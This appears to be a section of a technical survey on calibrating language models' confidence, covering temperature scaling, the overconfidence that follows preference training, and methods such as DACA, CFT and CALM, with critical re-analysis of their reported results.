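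A probe is a classifier, often a simple one, that predicts whether the answer is right from the model's hidden states (the activations inside the network), without using the original confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues do something similar with decision trees within each confidence bin, and where they find grouping loss, a probe should be able to recover some of it.

At this end of the list, corrections are hard to distinguish from fine-tuning. Adaptive Temperature Scaling counts as post-hoc recalibration and LoRA counts as fine-tuning because only LoRA changes what happens inside the model and can change its answers. The number of trained weights is a poor guide. The layer that Xie and colleagues add to Llama-2-7b-Chat for Adaptive Temperature Scaling has the same shape as one of the model's 32 layers, so it has about 200 million weights, while a LoRA adapter of rank 8 on the four attention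 matrices of every layer trains about 8 million.

When judging calibration training, it matters whether a correction uses anything besides the model's confidence. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a Platt-scaled one tests whether training made the confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If it did, comparing the fine-tuned model with a probe on the model before fine-tuning tests whether the hidden states already contained the needed information or the weights had to change to produce it.

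## How much of the damage from preference training one temperature undoes

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with pretrained models, but in a quick experiment they also tested versions trained with human feedback (RLHF) to be helpful and harmless. These versions looked very poorly calibrated. Dividing their logits by a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on all three evaluations tested.

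A single temperature brought confidence and accuracy together on three different tasks, which would have been unlikely if RLHF had destroyed the information about which answers were doubtful. The result suggests that training had mostly stretched the log-odds by a common factor. Kadavath and colleagues noted a parallel in earlier work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a pretrained model run at a lower temperature. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature could fix. Their evidence for the temperature fix is a set of calibration curves, which can look good even if training has reduced the model's discrimination.

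### Why one number can be nearly enough

Reward training can act like a temperature, as an idealised calculation shows. The calculation assumes a group of two-option questions that a model can't distinguish, where the more likely answer is right with probability $q$. If the model assigns that answer probability $p$, its expected log loss is lowest at $p = q$. Its expected reward, with one point per right answer, is $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$. For any $q$ above 0.5, this is highest at $p = 1$, so training for reward alone pushes the model towards certainty.

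RLHF usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. If the original model was calibrated, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{2q-1}{\beta}.$$

For $q$ near 0.5, the last term is close to the original log-odds divided by $2\beta$. Training then multiplies the log-odds by about $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, and a temperature equal to that factor reverses the change. With $\beta = 1/3$, the factor is 2.5.

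| Chance of being right | Confidence after training | After $T = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.95 |

The correction is nearly exact for mid-range confidences and somewhat too strong for the highest ones. The confidences stay in the same order only because the reward in this example depends solely on correctness. If a reward model also favours, say, longer answers, it adds an amount to the log-odds that is unrelated to correctness, and a temperature can't remove that.

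### Chat models remain overconfident but informative

Later models are also poorly calibrated, but their probabilities still help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. Most were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated. Yet average AUROC rose with accuracy, from 0.52 for Falcon 7B (29% accuracy) to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo (87% accuracy).

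Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. That is fair for the better models, but the researchers didn't test the pretrained versions, so they can't say how much was lost. The loss could be sizeable in some models. SOLAR 10.7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo both answered about 67% of the questions correctly, but SOLAR's AUROC was 0.60 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.76.

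Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six recent models on MMLU. The average ECE was 0.06 before instruction tuning and 0.19 after. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, raised the average to 0.22.

The chat format also affects confidence when the model judges a given answer. With the P(True) method, the models' confidence was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. A temperature fitted to one of these formats would therefore be wrong for the other.

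### A temperature without labels

Fitting a temperature normally takes labelled questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid this by using the pretrained model as the reference. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), puts unlabelled questions to both models and keeps those on which the two choose the same answer. It then picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities $q_k$ closest to the pretrained model's probabilities $p_k$:

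$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{agreements}} \; \sum_k p_k(x) \log \frac{p_k(x)}{q_k(x; T)}.$$

The temperature fit must exclude questions on which the models disagree, because the pretrained model's confidence concerns its own answer, not the post-trained model's. Suppose the pretrained model gives option B 80% and the post-trained model chooses A. Matching their confidence would lower the post-trained model's confidence in A, even if post-training had corrected a mistake. When Luo and colleagues included such questions, the fitted temperature was too high and the models became underconfident.

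They also state that the best temperature for a question is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an even share of the probability. This is true for two options but not always for four. For example, if the post-trained logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0 and the pretrained probabilities are 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.05, the best temperature is about 1.4. The practical case for dropping disagreements doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

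The table gives averages over the 57 MMLU subjects.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with DACA | ECE with labelled temperature scaling | Brier, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% | 0.235, 0.154, 0.159 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.38% | 8.39% | 8.66% | 0.179, 0.144, 0.146 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 16.20% | 9.47% | 8.59% | 0.199, 0.174, 0.173 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 12.87% | 7.84% | 8.36% | 0.143, 0.120, 0.126 |

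DACA can beat ordinary temperature scaling on MMLU even though it uses no labels, because both methods fitted a separate temperature for each subject on a small validation set, where a few unlucky labels can skew ordinary temperature scaling. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with more data for fitting, the two methods were almost equal. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's ECE fell from 19.8% to 3.5% with DACA and to 3.6% with labels. The larger errors left on MMLU may partly reflect the small number of test questions per subject, since ECE tends to come out too high on small samples.

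A pretrained model from another family can also serve as the reference. Using Gemma-3-12B to set the temperature for GPT-4o, whose pretrained version is not public, cut the ECE on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%.

The most direct evidence on preference training comes from a series of Llama-3.1-8B models that the research institute Ai2 released after successive stages of training. Luo and colleagues applied DACA to each model on MedMCQA.

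| Training so far | ECE, before and after DACA | Brier, before and after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.9% → 4.6% | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 25.1% → 5.4% | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 25.2% → 6.0% | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO raised the Brier score by 0.045, and scaling with a single temperature removed the whole increase. RLVR then changed almost nothing, although in other experiments it has left confidence no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Without knowing each model's accuracy, we can't rule out that DPO made the model more accurate but its confidence worse at making this distinction, and that the two effects cancelled. Because the Brier scores match so closely, any such loss would have to be small or offset by a large gain in accuracy.

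### When training also changes discrimination

A temperature cannot explain every change that further training brings. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same seven benchmarks, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the others. The model's original training had already ended with reinforcement learning. For classification, they used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence, and for mathematics and trivia they asked the model whether its own answer was correct.

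| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie, Liu and Yao conclude that SFT restores reliable confidence while GRPO and DPO degrade it. Their averages only partly support the claim about GRPO and DPO, because both methods lowered the ECE and only DPO lowered the AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which is plausible because GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and cut the ECE by 2.8.

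They report no temperature-scaled baseline, so a change of scale could in principle explain the fall from 0.163 to 0.034, but not the rise in AUROC. On four of the seven tasks, the confidence comes from two options, where temperature scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged. SFT raised it on all four, by 0.07 on average. For mathematics problems, it rose from 0.773 to 0.897.

The published results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, allow a closer check because accuracy hardly changed. Xie, Liu and Yao sort each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence and give the accuracy and mean confidence of each group. From these we can estimate the Brier score, and what it would be if a correction set every group's confidence to its accuracy.

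| Version | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.255 | 0.829 | 0.272 | 0.167 |
| SFT | 0.050 | 0.908 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| GRPO | 0.191 | 0.869 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| DPO | 0.172 | 0.851 | 0.185 | 0.149 |

SFT improved the Brier score by 0.148. Recalibrating the starting model alone would have improved it by 0.105, or about 70% as much. When both models are recalibrated, the SFT model still scores better by 0.046, which is what training added. These figures are rough because using ten groups loses some detail and the ideal correction uses the test answers.

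A single temperature would also do less than the ideal correction here. In the starting model, one tenth of the answers had a mean confidence of 0.98, but only 34% of them were right, and no temperature can fully correct that error. After GRPO, confidence jumps from near zero to near one at about the point where half the answers are right, which is the kind of error a temperature can correct.

GRPO and DPO also improved discrimination on TriviaQA, which doesn't fit the claim that they degrade confidence. They probably improved it because all three training sets included the model's own answers to the trivia and mathematics questions, labelled right or wrong. SFT therefore helps partly because it teaches the model to judge its own answers on these same benchmarks, and it may help less elsewhere.

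DPO caused some damage that rescaling cannot repair, lowering AUROC on the mathematics problems from 0.773 to 0.629. For these problems, the rejected response in each training pair was an empty string, so the model learned from these pairs to prefer a solution to no solution, rather than a right solution to a wrong one. Only the separate self-evaluation examples contrasted right and wrong.

### Why likelihood training tends to calibrate

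Nakkiran and colleagues use a theorem to argue that language models are calibrated after pretraining or SFT. Let $c$ be a model's confidence in its most probable answer, summed over all wordings of that answer. A correction adds an amount $\tau(c)$, which depends only on $c$, to the log-odds of that answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this form lowers its log loss. Platt scaling and a temperature applied to the single confidence $c$ both have this form.

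Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining comes close to this point, which the theorem doesn't show. They tested the assumption in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence by agreement among 50 sampled answers. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

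In a comparison of versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was markedly miscalibrated. The theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning.

Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, even without preference training. Pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning tended to be underconfident on easy school problems and overconfident on harder ones. The easy set would need a temperature below 1 and the hard set a temperature above 1, so a temperature fitted to either set would worsen calibration on the other.

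Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe two other proposed explanations for the overconfidence that follows preference training. Reward models may favour confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct, and optimising for the preferred answer may take probability away from reasonable alternatives. Both ideas have led to methods that retrain the models involved.

### Overconfidence from facts the model already knows

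SFT can cause overconfidence too, despite its likelihood objective. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, trace this to training questions that the model can already answer. They sorted questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, into known and unknown by sampling the model's answers before training, then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown to all known. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and on two other datasets.

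Accuracy and confidence rose together with unknown questions, but with known questions accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps while confidence kept climbing. Guo and colleagues described this second pattern in image classifiers. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually stop pretraining before the loss on new data starts to rise, whereas fine-tuning on familiar facts can easily go past that point.

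Training on known questions does more than rescale the model's confidence. After 600 steps, the model trained on known questions had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. The model trained on known questions also had an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Removing known questions does not reliably fix the problem. Dropping a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset of science exam questions but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

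Wang and colleagues instead keep the known questions but penalize high confidence on them during training. On OpenBookQA, ordinary fine-tuning gave an ECE of 11.2%, temperature scaling 9.9% and the best form of their penalty 2.5%. The temperature baseline looks too weak, though. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no dataset with 1,000 questions for fitting, temperature scaling lowered the ECE only from 9.5% to 7.7%. At the temperature with the lowest log loss, a model can't remain overconfident at every confidence level on the questions used for fitting, so an error this large suggests a poorly fitted temperature. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much the penalty improves on well-fitted temperature scaling, although the difference in AUROC between known and unknown questions doesn't depend on this comparison.

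## Calibration training on multiple-choice questions, within and across domains

A single temperature can remove much of the overconfidence that preference training causes, but fitting it requires suitable labelled questions. Two related methods instead aim to correct the model itself, so that its confidence stays accurate on other kinds of question. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the same researchers, followed it with a more elaborate method, CALM, in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*.

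Both papers use the same four chat models: Vicuna-7B and DPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Both describe Vicuna as RLHF-trained, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that matched their preferences would give the favoured response 70% of the probability that the two share, but RLHF and DPO often push its share well past that, an effect known as preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The overconfidence they find after DPO fits this account but doesn't establish preference collapse as the cause, since any training that rewards the likelier answer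 could have the same effect.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the loss

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct letter $y$ after question $x$. The full algorithm also has a calibration term, but Xiao and colleagues found that it made little difference to CFT and reported results without it. What they tested under this name is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning of a LoRA adapter, at a low learning rate.

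The training questions came from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The in-domain test used 2,000 other questions from the same sources, and the out-of-domain test used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The table gives the ECE before any correction, after temperature scaling and after CFT.

| Model | In-domain: none | Temperature | CFT | ARC: none | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
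| Llama-3.1 | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

CFT had lower in-domain ECE than temperature scaling on all four models, but the difference was large only on Llama. On ARC-Challenge, CFT did clearly better on OLMo and Mistral, temperature scaling did better on Vicuna, and the two were level on Llama. Xiao and colleagues also report class-wise ECE, which measures the calibration of the probabilities for all four answer letters, not only the chosen one. By that measure, temperature scaling beat CFT in-domain on every model, with 0.034 against 0.058 on Llama, for example.

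Xiao and colleagues chose the temperature to minimise ECE on a validation set, while the CFT runs they reported had no calibration term. Temperature scaling therefore optimised calibration directly in their experiments and CFT did not, although they give direct optimisation as one reason for CFT's advantage.

A second version, regularised CFT, uses the calibration term and also trains the model to predict the text of the questions. Each round sorts the training questions into bins by confidence and computes the accuracy $q_m$ in bin $m$. The target for a question in that bin puts probability $q_m$ on the model's top option and spreads the remaining $1-q_m$ over the others in their existing order. The calibration term is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and this target. Since the target depends only on those probabilities and the bin's accuracy, this term trains the network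 to imitate a post-hoc correction. Any improvement in discrimination has to come from the rest of the loss.

The calibration term, at the weight Xiao and colleagues recommend, barely changed ECE for three of the four models. Llama's ECE was 0.088 without the term and 0.090 with it, and the changes for OLMo and Mistral were just as small. All three lost between 3 and 8 points of accuracy. Vicuna's ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83% to 60%. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the calibration term alone, every model had an ECE of 0.013 or less but was right about as often as random guessing.

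The accuracies in this part of the study are also hard to believe. Regularised CFT raised Mistral's accuracy from 63% to 83% in-domain, but only from 76% to 78% on ARC-Challenge. In the later study, no method trained on a similar mix of questions got Mistral above 67%. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data.

Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off between accuracy and calibration with a theory of two regimes. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with zero ECE, and they call models above it non-calibratable. But no such limit exists for the ECE of the chosen answer. A model that is right 83% of the time could assign a confidence of 0.83 to each answer it chooses and split the rest equally among the other options. This would bring its ECE to zero without changing its answers. The trade-off comes from how this particular loss behaves in training.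 The study omits the obvious remedy of fitting a temperature to the fine-tuned model.

### How CALM works

Jin and colleagues observe that a temperature fitted on one dataset often fails on another. They suspect three causes: a single number is too crude, the model's weights are fixed, and the fit depends too closely on the labels in the calibration set. CALM changes all three at once.

Instead of one temperature, it gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own scale $d_y$ and shift $l_y$:

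$$f_{\alpha,\theta}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{d_y z_y(x) + l_y}}{\sum_v e^{d_v z_v(x) + l_v}}.$$

Here $z_y(x)$ is the logit, $\alpha$ is the set of all scales and shifts, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. If every $d_y$ equals $1/T$ and every $l_y$ is zero, this is temperature scaling. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so CALM adds about 257,000 parameters.

CALM learns these numbers and the weights together, as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation nested inside another:

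$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H\bigl(f_{\alpha,\theta(\alpha)}(\cdot \mid x_i)\bigr) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta(\alpha) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log f_{\alpha,\theta}(y_j \mid x_j).$$

The upper level maximises the entropy $H = -\sum_y f(y)\log f(y)$ on $m$ held-out inputs by adjusting the scales and shifts. This step needs no labels, and it lowers confidence because entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the lower level, the weights must minimise the ordinary task loss on $n$ training examples, given those scales and shifts.

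Solving this exactly would take second derivatives of a model with billions of weights, so Jin and colleagues approximate it. In each round they copy the model and train the copy for 20 steps on the task loss. The difference in loss between model and copy shows how far the model is from the lower-level optimum. They then update everything along

$$g_H + \lambda\, g_q, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \gamma - \frac{\langle g_q, g_H\rangle}{\lVert g_q \rVert^2}\right),$$

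where following $g_H$ raises entropy, following $g_q$ closes the gap in task loss, and $\gamma$ is a constant. If raising entropy already closes the gap fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero. If the two goals conflict, the task loss gets more weight.

Neither level compares confidence with accuracy. Jin and colleagues argue that as entropy rises, an overconfident model moves towards underconfidence and may be well calibrated at some point on the way. But the constraint doesn't determine where the model stops. A flexible network can cancel a change of scale, for instance by doubling its logits when the scales halve. If the lower level were solved exactly, the scales and shifts would therefore have little effect on the final probabilities. In practice the stopping point depends on the learning rates and the number of steps, so the choice of those settings is unusually important.

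### CALM against temperature scaling

For the in-domain arm, Jin and colleagues trained and tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. For the out-of-domain arm, they trained on Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 general instructions with responses, and tested on the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE, with the fitted temperature in brackets.

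| Model | No correction | Temperature, in-domain | CALM, in-domain | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 (2.18) | 0.175 | 0.251 (0.53) | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 (1.42) | 0.038 | 0.095 (0.85) | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.112 | 0.059 (1.98) | 0.086 | 0.061 (1.48) | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 (6.44) | 0.253 | 0.274 (2.00) | 0.082 |

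When labelled exam questions were available, temperature scaling calibrated every model better than CALM did, and by a wide margin on Llama and Mistral. When both methods used Alpaca, CALM did better on three of the four models. Temperature scaling with Alpaca also left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were with no correction. Both models were already overconfident on exam questions, and the temperature fitted on Alpaca was below 1, which made them more overconfident.

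Jin and colleagues reran CFT as a baseline, and the in-domain results contradict the earlier study.

| Model | Temperature, Xiao and colleagues | Temperature, Jin and colleagues | CFT, Xiao and colleagues | CFT, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 0.241 |
| Vicuna | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.239 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.237 |
| Mistral | 0.080 | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.245 |

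The test questions differ somewhat because the later study adds ARC-Challenge, but the earlier study's temperatures were probably far from optimal, at least for Llama. With better-fitted temperatures, the later study got about the same ECE as CFT did in the earlier one, so CFT's in-domain lead may be due more to a weak baseline than to training.

Both versions of CFT are close to plain supervised fine-tuning. In the rerun, the calibration term had a thousandth of the weight of the task loss. But the learning rate was 20 times higher than in the earlier study, and training changed the models more. Vicuna's accuracy rose by 12 points, compared with 1 point before. Wang and colleagues saw confidence keep rising after accuracy had levelled off, and the same may have happened in the rerun. If so, the same loss can restore calibration or ruin it, depending on how far training goes.

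### Why the temperature failed to transfer

Jin and colleagues conclude that a fitted temperature is tied to its dataset. Their experiment is an extreme test of this, because Alpaca contains free-text responses and no exam questions. A temperature fitted on Alpaca reflects how predictable those responses are, which has little to do with how often a model picks the right letter in a medical exam. When they turned Alpaca into multiple-choice questions for another baseline, the correct answer was always option A and the alternatives were trivial, so they discarded the result.

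They didn't test whether a temperature fitted on some sets of exam questions carries over to a different set, but Xiao and colleagues in effect did. Their ARC-Challenge results use temperatures fitted on the other three question sets, and these lowered the ECE of all four models, the same four that Jin and colleagues used. The shared temperature that Shen and colleagues tested on MMLU also carried over to unseen subjects. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on free-form questions, fitting a temperature on six datasets and applying it to six others. The average ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.071, and the Brier score from 0.198 to 0.183. Temperatures fitted on the test datasets' own labels lowered the Brier score to 0.178, so the temperature from the other datasets gave about three quarters of that improvement.

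Transfer can still fail between similar tasks. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder version. Corrections fitted on GSMHard, however, generally made calibration worse on GSM8K, probably because a correction strong enough for hard problems lowers confidence too far on easy ones.

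It is also hard to predict which transfers will fail. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied judge models that state the probability that another model's answer is correct. They moved corrections between eight kinds of task and tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicted how badly a correction would transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model had written the answers.

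A few labels from the new task helped much more. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, while a temperature fitted on just 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. Some of that difference may arise because temperature scaling fits one parameter and Platt scaling fits two. On MMLU, Shen and colleagues found that about 30 labelled questions per subject were enough for ordinary temperature scaling to match their label-free method. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that fitting a temperature for each task is normal practice, much like training a LoRA adapter for each task.

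Without labels from the new domain, training can't guarantee calibration there either. Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can do so using labelled data from one domain and unlabelled data from another, without an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose a model's answers in the new domain could be right either 25% or 75% of the time, and the unlabelled questions look the same in both cases. A confidence of 0.50 is off by 0.25 in both cases, and any other value is further off in one of them. The same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned model, so CALM's success on exam questions depends on a favourable relation between Alpaca and those questions.

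The results don't show that the weights have to change, either. Jin and colleagues cite *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) for the failure of single temperatures, but the method proposed there is also post-hoc. It fits a temperature on each of several domains and learns to predict the right one for a new input. Xie and colleagues fitted their input-dependent temperature on Alpaca-style data and at least halved the ECE on MMLU for three chat models with frozen weights. But more flexibility isn't enough by itself. In the same experiments, fitting a separate scale and shift for every token, the post-hoc counterpart of CALM's parameters, raised the ECE on MMLU for all three models.

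### How the settings were chosen

CALM needs one learning rate for the weights and another for the scales and shifts. In the out-of-domain arm, Jin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of these rates for each model and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those that retained more than 80% of the model's original accuracy. Computing that ECE requires labelled multiple-choice questions, and Alpaca has no usable ones. The ECEs they list for the chosen settings are also identical to the final test results. They therefore appear to have used the test questions to choose the settings.

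If they did, CALM benefited from exam labels that the Alpaca temperature did not use. A matching baseline would try 12 temperatures on the exam questions and keep the best. Its ECE should be close to those of the in-domain temperatures, which range from 0.022 to 0.059 and are lower than those of CALM from Alpaca on every model. Fitting a temperature takes less than a minute, while a CALM run takes about two hours on one A100 GPU, or about a day for all 12 combinations.

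Jin and colleagues ran a narrower search for the baseline that most directly tests CALM's design, an entropy penalty added to the task loss. They tried only two penalty weights, 0.00001 and 0.000001, and concluded that no fixed weight could match the bilevel constraint. A penalty that small has almost no effect on training, so this baseline was again close to plain fine-tuning, and a useful weight may be well above both values.

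Results also varied between runs. Jin and colleagues repeated the out-of-domain training with three random seeds at the chosen settings.

| Model | ECE in the main table | Mean and standard deviation over three seeds | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 0.178 |
| Vicuna | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 0.112 |
| Mistral | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 0.335 |

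The gains on Vicuna and OLMo are stable but small, and the Alpaca temperature did better on OLMo. The gains over no correction are large on Llama and Mistral, but three runs are too few to distinguish them from chance. Mistral's average ECE was nearly twice the figure in the main table.

### Accuracy, and the missing scores

CALM trained on Alpaca changed the accuracy of Vicuna and OLMo by less than a point, but lowered Llama's by 2.4 points and Mistral's by 8.2. Llama also lost 5.8 points on average across five general language benchmarks. In-domain, CALM raised the accuracy of all four models by 1.0 to 2.5 points.

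After CALM, Mistral answered 51.6% of the questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.082. A model with that accuracy would have the same ECE if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.598, even though its confidence couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mistral's confidence may be far more informative than that, but we can't tell without a Brier score or AUROC.

One comparison suggests that the lower ECE and the lost accuracy are connected. When Jin and colleagues replaced CALM's separate scales and shifts with one scale and one shift for all tokens, Mistral kept its accuracy of 59.9%, but its ECE was 0.314, barely better than with no correction. They attribute this to differences in overconfidence between the options, which a single scale can't correct. That may be right, but separate scales and shifts for the letters can also change which letter the model chooses. Also, the tokens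 for A to D occur in Alpaca mostly as ordinary text, and it isn't clear why values learned there should suit exam options.

Neither study fitted a temperature to a model after calibration training. This may make CALM look worse in-domain than it is, because its ECEs of 0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral may be mostly scale error that a temperature could remove. The omission also leaves CFT's benefits uncertain. CFT's small gains in accuracy suggest that the models learned something from the questions, but ECE doesn't measure whether their confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

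### Free-form answers

Jin and colleagues also trained the models on PopQA, a set of questions about named people, places and things, and tested them on TriviaQA. For each of 300 questions, they sampled 20 answers and measured confidence by the agreement among them.

| Model | No correction | CFT, best of three weights | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
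| OLMo-2 | 0.072 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Mistral | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Mean | 0.085 | 0.111 | 0.067 |

CALM had the lowest mean ECE, and CFT did worse than no correction. CALM's advantage over no correction comes entirely from Vicuna and Mistral, where it is 0.03 to 0.04. That is not much more than the standard error of an accuracy measured on 300 questions, which is nearly 0.03. The experiment has no post-hoc baseline, although Platt scaling could have corrected the agreement shares using the labelled PopQA questions that the other methods trained on.

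## Supervised fine-tuning on graded answers

CFT and CALM train a model to give correct answers or good responses without using its own mistakes. A more direct method is to collect a model's answers, grade them, and train a model to predict the grades. If the answers stay fixed, any improvement comes from changes in the confidence estimates, not from higher accuracy.

### Stated confidence in arithmetic

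In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence after each of its answers. They used about 10,000 problems, mostly addition and subtraction. The target confidence was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of the same type, such as additions with a given number of digits. Right and wrong answers to the same type of problem therefore had the same target. They also trained a version on whether each individual answer was right or wrong, and used the probability it assigned to "True" after the answer as its confidence.

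They tested both versions on unfamiliar problems. The Multiply-divide set was slightly harder for GPT-3 than the training problems. The Multi-answer set, with questions such as "Name any prime number below 208", was much easier. The constant in the table is the single confidence that scored best on the training problems.

| Confidence | Multi-answer: Brier | ECE | Brier without gaps | Multiply-divide: Brier | ECE | Brier without gaps |
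|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | ≤ 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.190 | ≤ 0.119 |
| "True" probability, trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | ≤ 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.071 | ≤ 0.112 |
| Token probability, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | ≤ 0.260 | 0.104 | 0.094 | ≤ 0.095 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.244 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.146 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the written confidence generalises reasonably well to both sets. That conclusion is generous for Multiply-divide, where the written confidence did no better than the constant baseline and the untrained token probabilities did best. On Multi-answer, the written confidence did clearly better than the alternatives, but every method was badly underconfident because the problems were easier than those in training.

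The study didn't recalibrate any of these confidences, but its figures set an upper limit on what the Brier scores would be after recalibration. Removing the average gap between confidence and accuracy in every bin lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE, which gives the limits in the columns headed "without gaps". On Multi-answer, the written number's large lead over the "True" probability could then disappear. The lead is therefore evidence of better calibration under this shift, not of better discrimination.

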